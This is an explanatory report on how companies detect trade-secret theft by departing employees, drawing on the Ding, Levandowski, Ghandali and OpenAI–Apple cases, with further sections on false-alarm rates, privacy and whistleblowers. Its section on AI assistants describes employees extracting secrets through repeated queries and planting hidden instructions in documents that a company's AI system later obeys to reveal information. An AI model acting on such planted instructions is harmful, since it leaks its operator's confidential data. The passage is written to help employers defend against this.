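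The prosecution of Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google hardware engineer, bears on how far an employer can rely on a leaver's signed declaration. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, she sent hundreds of files, including Google trade secrets, to an outside communications platform. TechSpot puts the number at more than 300. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit stating that she had not shared Google's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

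Prosecutors allege that she and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, next looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them. The couple allegedly kept opening Google's files on their personal devices and, over several months, photographed hundreds of computer screens showing material from Google and from Khosravi's employer, another technology company. The night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen. Police arrested the couple and her sister Soroor, who had also worked at Google, in February 2026. All three are presumed innocent.

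If the indictment is accurate, detection ended Ghandali's access to Google's systems but did not recover the files she already had, and her declaration did not stop the couple from using them. Asking her to sign it may even have been counterproductive, because it would have shown her that Google was suspicious. The declaration was mainly useful to prosecutors. In the indictment, the Justice Department (2026) lists "false, signed affidavits" among the ways the defendants concealed the scheme. Linwei Ding also signed a declaration before leaving Google.

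Google could not have detected the photographs of Khosravi's screen, since the computer belonged to another company. That company would also have had trouble detecting them, because photographing a screen does not move any files. Its logs would show only that an authorised employee had opened a document.

An employer that suspects theft should therefore save the logs and collect the devices before asking any questions, as Apple did with Zhang. It should also be careful about telling a suspect to delete the files and sign a statement confirming the deletion, because deletion can destroy evidence of what the person took and where else they sent it. A forensic examiner can prevent this loss by copying the material first, if the employee agrees or a court orders it.

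### What OpenAI says it found four months later

A review can also come far too late. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court hearing Apple's suit that one of its former employees had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. He had joined from Apple and returned there after six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). The files allegedly included detailed images of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI says he sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, his last day.

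OpenAI says it learned of this through "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit". Apple filed the lawsuit on July 10, so the discovery came at least 38 days after he left. Apple says OpenAI first raised the matter on October 9, 129 days after he left.

If the allegation is true, either nobody at OpenAI reviewed his activity in June or a review missed the transfers. A review of the previous week's activity would have covered at least the final transfers, and a large batch of product files going to a personal account is relatively easy to notice. Catching them might have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI also alleges that he later presented its product plans to senior Apple leaders, including the vice president of operations in Asia.

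In June, midnight in Singapore is 9 a.m. the previous day in California, so a reviewer who searched only for activity on "June 2" by California time would have missed those files.

Apple denies having the material. It says it began an investigation on the afternoon of October 9 and told OpenAI on October 12 that it had found no OpenAI confidential information. It asked for details so that it could search again, and says OpenAI went to court instead of answering. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) adds that, according to Apple's lawyers, the phone numbers OpenAI had identified didn't match the one the former OpenAI employee used for work at Apple. Apple also told reporters that it has procedures to stop new employees from using a previous employer's secrets, according to KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files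 about unreleased device*.

Both companies could be right about the files. He could have sent them to personal accounts without putting them on Apple's systems, and Apple can search its own repositories much more easily than an employee's private email. He could also have given a presentation from memory. OpenAI asked the court for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. The court has made no finding.

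In the same case, OpenAI has attacked Apple's "sloppy procedures" for managing departures, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI's own account suggests that Apple is not the only company with this problem.

### How AI assistants change the evidence

A traditional exit review mostly looks for files that the employee moved, but someone with access to a company AI assistant may not need to move any. If the assistant can search internal documents, the employee can ask it to explain how a training method works, then copy the answer by hand or photograph it. The employee never opens the original document, and the answer may not contain any of its sentences.

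Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026), a law firm alert, describes several ways employees can use AI assistants to take trade secrets. An employee can ask many innocent-looking questions over several weeks and combine the answers later. Monitoring for bulk downloads will probably never detect this. Some assistants also let users export their stored "memory", a record of past conversations and context, to another account. If the company has set permissions carelessly, the assistant may also find secrets that the employee would never have located alone.

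The alert also warns about instructions hidden in documents. An employee could plant text that the company's AI system later treats as a command to reveal information. Revoking the employee's credentials would not remove the text, so the system could keep revealing information after the employee loses access.

Quinn Emanuel represents companies in these disputes and offers no figures, so it is unclear how often any of this happens. But the mechanisms are plausible, and they weaken some older detection methods. Reviewers should now count the documents an AI assistant retrieved for a person as well as those the person opened directly. They should also consider the person's questions to the assistant together. Forty questions about different parts of one chip design are more worrying than forty about different projects, though an engineer writing a handover note might also ask that many questions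 about one design.

An AI assistant's chat log can be better evidence than a file server's download log, because it may record why someone wanted a document and not just that they took it. In November 2026, Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in a New York state court. It alleges that he used a company-paid account with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan his move to a rival start-up called Rumor. It also alleges that the chatbot warned him he would be "toast" if he took Dorsia's confidential information with him, and that he ignored the warning, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. Dorsia's claims are unproven, and a cautious, honest person might also ask a chatbot about the risks of changing jobs.

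Presumably Dorsia could see the conversations because it paid for the account. If an engineer does the same planning with a personal account, the employer's logs may show only visits to the chatbot's website. Quinn Emanuel recommends reviewing the company's own records before the employee knows about the investigation. If the AI provider holds the other records, the employer can demand that it preserve them, or ask a court for an emergency order before the employee deletes the account.

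### How many flags are false alarms

Most people who leave take nothing important, so even a fairly accurate review will flag many innocent employees. Suppose 1,000 people leave a firm, and the review detects 70% of those who took material and wrongly flags 5% of those who did not.

| | If 2% took material | If 12% took material |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers who took something | 20 | 120 |
| Of these, flagged | 14 | 84 |
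| Of these, missed | 6 | 36 |
| Leavers who took nothing | 980 | 880 |
| Of these, flagged | 49 | 44 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14 of 63, or 22% | 84 of 128, or 66% |

In general, if a share b of leavers took something, the review detects a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then the share of flags that are right is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same review looks three times as trustworthy in the second column. The 12% comes from DTEX, a vendor, and may count trivial items, so the first column could be closer to the truth for serious theft.

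A detection rate of 70% is also optimistic, because CERT's figure for a 60-day window holds only if the reviewer recognises every theft. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, detection falls to 35%, and in the 2% case only about one in eight flags is correct.

A firm can improve on this by sending the flags to the data owners before anyone speaks to the employee. If the data owners clear nine in ten of the innocent people and mistakenly clear one in ten of the thieves, about 13 correct flags and 5 false ones remain in the 2% case, so 72% of the remaining flags are correct. This improvement is probably the best argument for CERT's fifth step.

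No check will catch every false alarm, so an interviewer should begin with an open question, such as whether the employee has work files on personal devices, and hear the answer before presenting the logs as proof.

### Privacy

In the United States, an employer can usually review its own systems and laptops, especially if employees have agreed to this. The same is not true of personal accounts, even when a work laptop gives access to them.

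In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a fitness company suspected that former employees had set up a competitor. One had left the login details for his personal email account on a company computer, and the company used them to read his messages. A federal court in New York held that this violated the Stored Communications Act, a law against unauthorised access to stored messages, and largely barred the company from using the emails as evidence.

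A forensic image can contain private material too. Before she left a home-care company, Marina Stengart used a work laptop to write to her lawyer through her personal email account. The company later imaged the laptop, and its lawyers read the messages left on the drive. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that she could reasonably expect those messages to stay private, despite the company's computer-use policy. A California appeals court reached a different conclusion in *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), where the employee had written to her lawyer from her work email account after the employer had warned staff that it might inspect such messages.

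An examiner can reduce this risk by searching the image for company file names and project terms instead of reading everything, and by setting aside anything that looks like correspondence with a lawyer.

Consent at hiring also has to be specific enough. Since 2023, California's privacy law has required larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect and how long they intend to keep it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private messages on a work account. The court found that the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A firm with offices in London and San Francisco may therefore need different review procedures at each.

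### Nationality

Moore and colleagues say that employers must treat insiders "consistently and fairly", whatever level of review they use. This matters partly because US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and partly because consistency affects the quality of the evidence.

Suppose two groups of 500 leavers each contain 10 thieves. A firm reviews everyone in the first group but only a quarter of the second, and detects 70% of the thieves it reviews. It will catch seven in the first group and about two in the second. The first group will appear roughly four times as likely to steal, and the firm may use that result to justify reviewing it more closely still.

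An employer that suspects a leaver of working for a foreign government needs evidence of that beyond evidence of theft. A federal judge in California acquitted a former Google engineer of espionage but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge ruled that proof of the theft did not show that the engineer had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics accused it of targeting people of Chinese descent. The department denied bias but accepted that the programme had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

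Carelessness can also hurt people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that Apple's outside lawyers emailed the wrong person after confusing "two Asian last names". OpenAI's account is plausible because the former employer has sued two different engineers called Liu. Reviewers should match people by employee number.

The simplest safeguard is to select leavers for review based on what they could access, and to use the same time window and search terms for everyone selected. Firms can still investigate specific evidence, such as one person's sudden burst of downloads.

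### Whistleblowers

Someone who collects documents to report wrongdoing can look exactly like a thief in the logs. They may open files outside their own job, copy them in the last days before leaving and send them to a personal account. An exit review may therefore expose a whistleblower. A whistleblower who is required to sign a declaration that they have kept nothing must either lie or reveal that they hold evidence.

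Employers have considerable power over leavers, who often have money at stake. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, said he had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

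Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in the documents. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The company replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

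The SEC had already punished a similar practice in 2023, when it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million. To receive their deferred pay, some departing employees had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.

Federal trade-secret law contains a specific protection. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, a person is immune from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in either of these ways:

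- in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
- in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public

Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under seal. The section does not cover disclosure to a journalist or on social media. It also gives little protection to an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to believe anyone broke the law. It does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into a system to get the documents.

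Employers have to mention this immunity in agreements that govern confidential information. According to Quinn Emanuel, an employer that omits the notice cannot claim exemplary damages (up to twice the actual damages) or attorney's fees in a federal trade-secret suit. The notice takes one paragraph, and an exit declaration is a sensible place to repeat it.

Courts have been more cautious about the copying itself, and tend to ask whether the person took roughly what the report required. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a General Dynamics subsidiary, copied almost 11 gigabytes of data after learning that the company was eliminating her job. She then sued over alleged fraud against the government. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy might protect a more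 selective whistleblower, but found that it did not protect Cafasso's "vast and indiscriminate appropriation".

In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal court in San Diego was more sympathetic to an internal auditor who had copied bank records and reported to regulators. It let him argue that whistleblower protections could defeat the bank's claims over at least some of the documents.

The immunity may also fail to end a lawsuit early, so a whistleblower who qualifies for it may still spend a long time proving it. Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, removed boxes of documents and a laptop from its offices and gave the documents to his lawyer. He said he was reporting wrongdoing, but in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016) a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because there was not yet enough evidence of what he had taken and why. The judge also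 ordered him to give up the documents.

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap in protection for employees who report dangers that are not clearly illegal. Developers of these models may not prevent or punish a report, by contract or otherwise, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

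SB 53's protection for reporting covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer or a contractor who notices the same danger may have to rely on older laws. SB 53 also does not settle how many internal documents an employee may copy to support a report.

An AI firm can deal with much of this in the review itself. It can state in the exit declaration that the declaration does not apply to material given to a regulator or a lawyer for a protected report. If a flagged employee says they copied files to make such a report, the case should go to a lawyer who doesn't answer to the managers whose conduct is in question. The reviewers can still ask how many files the person took and whether any went to a competitor, because a genuine report to the attorney general would not explain a second copy on a competitor's laptop.

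## Linwei Ding and Google's AI chip secrets

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He did nearly all of the copying between 19 and 8 months before he resigned. Google detected one of his uploads while he still worked there and questioned him about it, but it didn't find the earlier copying for another three weeks.

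### What Ding copied, and when

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's supercomputing data centres. From May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, he uploaded this information to a personal Google Cloud account by pasting material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading the PDFs.

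The number of files Ding allegedly took grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 confidential files, and the superseding indictment alleged more than 1,000. After the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The charges concerned 105 of these documents, which described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges did not cover any model weights.

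In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

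At trial, prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If so, the timing of the thefts depended on the needs of his new business and had little to do with his eventual resignation.

### The last weeks

Most of the dates below come from the superseding indictment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, Ding downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

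| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2023 | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, at a conference run by the start-up programme MiraclePlus |
| December 2 | While in China, he uploads more files from Google's network to a second personal account |
| December 4, 6 and 8 | Another employee scans his badge at his Google building in the United States, which makes him appear to be at work there |
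| December 8 | A Google investigator asks about the upload. Ding says he wanted evidence of his work and has no intention of leaving. He signs a declaration that he has permanently deleted all copies of non-public Google information |
| Between December 12 and 26 | He downloads the stolen trade secrets to his own computer |
| December 14 | He books a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7 |
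| December 26 | He resigns by email and gives January 5 as his last day |
| December 29 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his network access and locks his laptop remotely. It then searches his activity history and finds the uploads from 2022 and 2023 |
| January 4, 2024 | Google's security staff collect his work laptop and mobile device from his home |
| January 5 | His planned last day |
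| January 6 | The FBI searches his home and seizes his devices |
| January 13 | The FBI searches both of his personal accounts under a second warrant |

On or about December 29, Google found out that another employee had scanned Ding's badge, when investigators watched camera footage of the building's entrance. The employee said Ding had asked for this while he was travelling. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury the employee was Ding's former intern. It also reports that Google dismissed Ding at the end of December, so his employment may have ended a few days before the date he had chosen.

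### The trial and the rulings after it

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. A superseding indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Ding pleaded not guilty to all 14 counts.

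Ding's lawyers argued that Google and the prosecutors were treating breaches of company rules as crimes. "You are not here to decide whether Linwei was a bad employee," one of them told the jury. They also argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets. They said Google had published much of the technology in patents, and compared the rest to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres.

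The defence also attacked Google's security. It argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It also said that some documents had no confidentiality notice, while others, including an image of a cartoon, had one for no good reason. The defence added that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

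The puzzle-piece argument seems weak. A well-funded rival can buy chips and buildings, and prosecutors said their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process". Whether Ding used the files matters less than it seems, because the theft law covers copying a secret while intending to benefit someone other than its owner.

The criticism of Google's security is stronger. Prosecutors said Google limited the secrets to employees whose work related to them, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people being able to open many of the documents. If most of the company can open the sensitive files, an offboarding rule that selects departing employees by what they can access will cover nearly all of them.

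On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. Judge Vince Chhabria then rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On June 29 he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

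The judge overturned the espionage convictions largely because of when Ding copied the files. He regarded the theft as complete by April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December. Prosecutors responded by treating the December download as part of the same crime. In May, the judge questioned how moving files that Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them. In a June hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he doubted that prosecutors had ever presented the download to the jury as a theft. On August 20 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, writing that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage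 by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

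Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

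### What each control would have caught

**Revoking access** sooner would have prevented almost none of the theft. Google suspended Ding's access three days after he resigned, and prosecutors do not allege that he copied anything in that time. Even if Google had cut him off within a minute of his resignation email on December 26, that would have been 238 days after the last of the main uploads. Revocation could not have stopped the December download either, because he took those files from his personal account.

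**Notice-period limits** would not have prevented the main uploads either. Ding gave ten days' notice. Even if his contract had required six months, and he had resigned in early July to leave on the same day, those uploads would have ended two months before he resigned. Walking him out in July would have prevented the small upload on December 2, but Google caught that one anyway. Garden leave would not have delayed his next job, because he was already running his new company.

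An exit review could have found the theft only if it looked back much further than the 60 days that CERT's timing model supports. The table counts back from Ding's planned last day, January 5, 2024.

| Lookback window | Start date | What it would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | December 6, 2023 | Two of the three days with false badge scans, but no uploads |
| 60 days | November 6, 2023 | The December 2 upload and all of the false badge scans |
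| 180 days | July 9, 2023 | The same |
| 365 days | January 5, 2023 | Also the main uploads from January to May 2023 |
| 600 days | May 15, 2022 | Everything |

A 60-day review would have found one upload, which Google already knew about. The badge records would have been more useful, because a reviewer who compared them with the December 2 upload from China might have wondered when Ding had flown home. A good reviewer would then have searched further back. But one who treated 60 days as a fixed limit could have ended the review without seeing any of the 1,000 documents Ding had uploaded by May.

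Ding's last known upload was 34 days before his planned last day. CERT's measure counts only the last theft, so it would class him as a thief whom a 60-day review can catch, even though he had taken nearly all of the material at least eight months before leaving.

Google's search went back 19 months and worked. Google did not have to choose in advance how far back to look, because it had a specific reason to suspect Ding and had kept the logs. But it had that reason only by luck. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing on December 29. His flight was nine days later, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight. If the tip had arrived in mid-January, Ding would probably have been in Beijing with the files on his own computer.

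The search could not guarantee that Google had recovered every copy. The files had been in an online account since 2022, and Ding could have opened it at any time, including during his five months in China. The defence's statement that he never passed the files on is the most reassuring one for Google, but the defence also had the most reason to make it.

### The warning on December 8

Google's best chance to find the theft before Ding resigned came when it detected his December 2 upload. He had uploaded files to a personal account while in China, where Google automatically limits travelling employees' network access. Google asked him for an explanation and a signed declaration, but it seems to have left his access in place for another three weeks.

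Ding's explanation, that he only wanted a record of his work, was plausible. Engineers do save examples of their work for a promotion or a future job application, and a company of Google's size must see many similar uploads that are harmless. Suspending everyone who triggers an alert would be unfair and expensive, but searching one person's upload history takes little work. Google did it on or about the day the tip came in, with logs that must already have existed on December 8. If Google had run the same search before anyone spoke to Ding, it would have found the earlier uploads, and an investigator who knew about them would hardly have accepted his explanation.

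That search had to go back at least 220 days from December 8 to catch any of the earlier files, and 566 days to reach the first one. A company that detects even one suspicious upload should therefore search all the logs it still has, regardless of the window it uses for ordinary departures.

Google should also have checked where Ding was. On the day he answered the investigator's questions and dated the declaration, he was in China and a colleague was scanning his badge in the United States. Camera footage would have exposed this within hours and shown that he was deceiving the company, which is much harder to explain away than an upload.

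Google's next decision would have been difficult, because if it had confronted Ding with 1,000 stolen files while he was in Beijing, he might have stayed there. It would probably have been better to restrict his access to the chip documents on some routine pretext, preserve the logs, call the FBI and wait for him to come home. He did return, as shown by the ticket out of San Francisco he held when he resigned and by Google's collection of his laptop from his house. The risk of waiting was that he could make more copies in the meantime, as he in fact did.

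Ding's declaration was false and did not protect the files. By December 26, he had put the stolen trade secrets on his own computer. A search on December 8 might have allowed Google or the FBI to act before he made that extra copy, but it would not have undone the original theft, which by then was as much as 18 months old.

### What could have worked earlier

To prevent most of the loss, Google would have had to act between May 2022 and May 2023, when Ding was an ordinary employee who had not announced plans to leave.

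| Possible warning | Date | How much he had already uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| First uploads to a personal account | May 21, 2022 | Nothing |
| Job offer from Rongshu | June 2022 | He had started about three weeks earlier |
| Long stay in China | From October 29, 2022 | At least five months of uploads |
| Rongshu's head names him to investors as chief technology officer | April 17, 2023 | Nearly everything |
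| Public presentation of Zhisuan | November 24, 2023 | Everything except the December 2 files |
| False badge scans | December 4 to 8, 2023 | Everything |

**Upload detection** is the only control that could have stopped Ding near the start. Google had data-loss prevention software, which monitors files leaving a company's network, but Ding's method evaded it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. Such software often looks for known files or confidentiality labels, so it may miss a PDF made from pasted notes. But Google logged the transfers, so it could have counted them without knowing their contents.

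An alert based on the number of uploads would have had to count them over weeks, because Ding uploaded 1,255 documents over 346 days, or only about 25 a week. An alert for several hundred uploads in a day might never have gone off. However he spaced his uploads, he must have uploaded more than 100 documents in at least one 30-day period, because the 346 days fit into twelve such periods. An alert at 50 uploads in 30 days would therefore have flagged him. If he uploaded at a steady rate, it would have done so within about two weeks, after roughly 4% of the documents. Some honest employees would also reach 50 by uploading files such as tax forms or family photographs, so someone would have to check what the files were.

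Google could also have blocked uploads to personal accounts from the work laptops of people who handle chip designs. Ding could have photographed his screen instead, but 14,000 pages would have needed thousands of photographs, so he would probably have taken far less.

**Checks on outside employment** look weaker. Google's contract already barred outside work related to its business, but Ding didn't disclose his, and he could have lied on a yearly form too. The Rongshu offer came by private email, and the company's head named him as an officer at an investor meeting that Google had no reason to attend. A search of business registries might have found Zhisuan, but the company didn't exist until after the main uploads had ended. Searching Chinese registries for more than 100,000 employees would also produce many false matches between people with the same name, and most of the suspicion would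 fall on Chinese staff.

Monitoring public events is more realistic for a small group with access to the most valuable designs. Ding appeared on stage in Beijing as chief executive of a company in Google's field, and Google found out 35 days later. If Google had found out the next day, it would have known before he made the December 2 upload, downloaded the files to his computer and bought his ticket.

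**Travel and badge checks** had similar limits. Google's systems could raise an "Impossible Location Signal" when someone's account connected from one place and their badge opened a door in another. The December 2 upload took place on a Saturday and the first false scan on Monday, so Ding would have had barely enough time to fly home in between. On the days of the scans, the signal would have worked only if he also connected to Google's network from an internet address that showed he was abroad. Prosecutors have not said whether the signal was triggered.

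Ding's stay in China from October 2022 to March 2023 might have been a better reason to check for uploads. A company can reasonably check whether someone abroad for months is uploading work files to a personal account, if it does so for every long absence, wherever the person goes. A long visit to China is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since many engineers have family there, and Google may have approved Ding's. Even a check on the day he left for China could have found the uploads from the previous five months and prevented those that followed.

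## Anthony Levandowski and the Waymo–Uber dispute

Anthony Levandowski, a more senior engineer than Ding, ran the laser-sensor team in Google's self-driving car project. He left in January 2016, almost eight years before Ding resigned, to found a start-up that Uber, a competitor, bought seven months later. He had downloaded about 14,000 files 47 days before he resigned, so a 60-day lookback window would have covered the download. Google had the logs but did not discover the download until about eight months after he left.

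### The download and the departure

Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped found its self-driving car project, Chauffeur, which became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. His team designed LiDAR sensors, which send out laser pulses and measure the reflections to work out the size, shape and distance of nearby objects.

Most of the dates below come from the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017), in which Judge William Alsup set out the evidence in Waymo's civil suit. The rest come from the *United States’ Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2020), which prosecutors filed in the later criminal case.

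| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2015 | Levandowski searches Google's intranet for how to log in to SVN, the server that holds the project's hardware designs |
| December 11 | He downloads over 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from SVN to his work laptop |
| December 14 | He connects a portable storage device to the work laptop for about eight hours, and moves the files to his personal MacBook |
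| December 18 | He wipes the work laptop by installing a new operating system |
| December 20 | He meets Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, to discuss a sale of his planned company |
| January 4 and 11, 2016 | He downloads about six more documents from Google Drive to a personal device |
| January 12 | He holds a recruitment meeting at his home, which Google employees attend |
| January 15 | He forms the company, Ottomotto, usually called Otto |
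| January 25 | He holds a second meeting, where recruits receive offer letters |
| January 27 | He resigns without notice |
| February 22 | Uber and Otto sign a term sheet, an outline of the sale |
| April 11 | They sign a binding agreement |
| August | Uber buys Otto for about $680 million and puts Levandowski in charge of its self-driving cars |

Prosecutors say Levandowski began talking with Uber around May 2015. Uber first saw Otto as a possible supplier, but by autumn the two sides were discussing an acquisition. The term sheet tied part of the payment to LiDAR milestones, so Levandowski stood to gain from building the kind of sensor that many of the files described.

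As a senior manager, Levandowski had no routine need for the circuit-board drawings on the SVN server, and he had to request credentials and install special software before he could download them. According to prosecutors, he used the server only once.

Two colleagues who followed Levandowski to Otto also exported files before leaving at the end of July 2016. Sameer Kshirsagar, who negotiated with LiDAR suppliers, exported five documents from Google Drive in June and July, and Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer, exported three in July. Kshirsagar swore that he had needed the documents for his job at Waymo and had kept no copies. His account is plausible, since a manager might easily export five documents in two months of honest work.

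### How Waymo found out

*A Stray Email Caused Google's Waymo to Sue Uber and Otto* (Korosec, 2017) traced the lawsuit to a supplier's mistake, but Waymo had already found the download. In summer 2016, the company became suspicious because so many employees were leaving to join Levandowski. Around October, Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, searched the records and found the downloads by all three men. That month, Google began a private arbitration against Levandowski.

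On December 13, 2016, 321 days after Levandowski left, employees at Gorilla Circuits, which made LiDAR components for Waymo, accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email about an order for Uber. The email was titled "OTTO FILES" and included drawings of a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. In February 2017, Waymo also obtained a document in which Otto told the state of Nevada that it had a custom-built 64-laser LiDAR. Waymo sued Uber and Otto on February 23, almost 13 months after Levandowski's departure.

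The logs showed that Levandowski had copied the files, and the email was the first good evidence that Uber might be using them. But the email was partly misleading. An expert witness for Waymo concluded from the drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's sensor used a lens design Waymo had patented. Uber's current sensor had a different design, and Alsup called the patent claims "meritless" at that stage.

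### The settlement, the plea and the pardon

In May 2017, Judge Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and said that Uber knew or should have known this when it hired him. But he also thought Waymo had claimed far too much by listing 121 trade secrets, one of which he dismissed as "Optics 101". Two other claims were more convincing, because details of Uber's circuit boards matched Waymo's and Uber could not credibly explain why.

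His injunction was therefore fairly narrow. It ordered Uber to return the files and to account for everyone there who had seen any part of them, according to Courthouse News. It also took Levandowski off LiDAR work but let Uber's self-driving programme continue, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Uber Takes Hit in Car-Tech Fight*. Uber said its searches had found none of the files on its servers. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Uber fired him later that month.

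The case went to trial in February 2018, and the companies settled within a week, before the jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber maintained that it had not. In the settlement, Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares. The Associated Press's *Ex-Google engineer charged in Uber self-driving theft case* (2019) puts their value at $245 million, and FreightWaves' *Autonomous vehicle whiz kid Levandowski pleads guilty to federal charges* puts it at $244 million.

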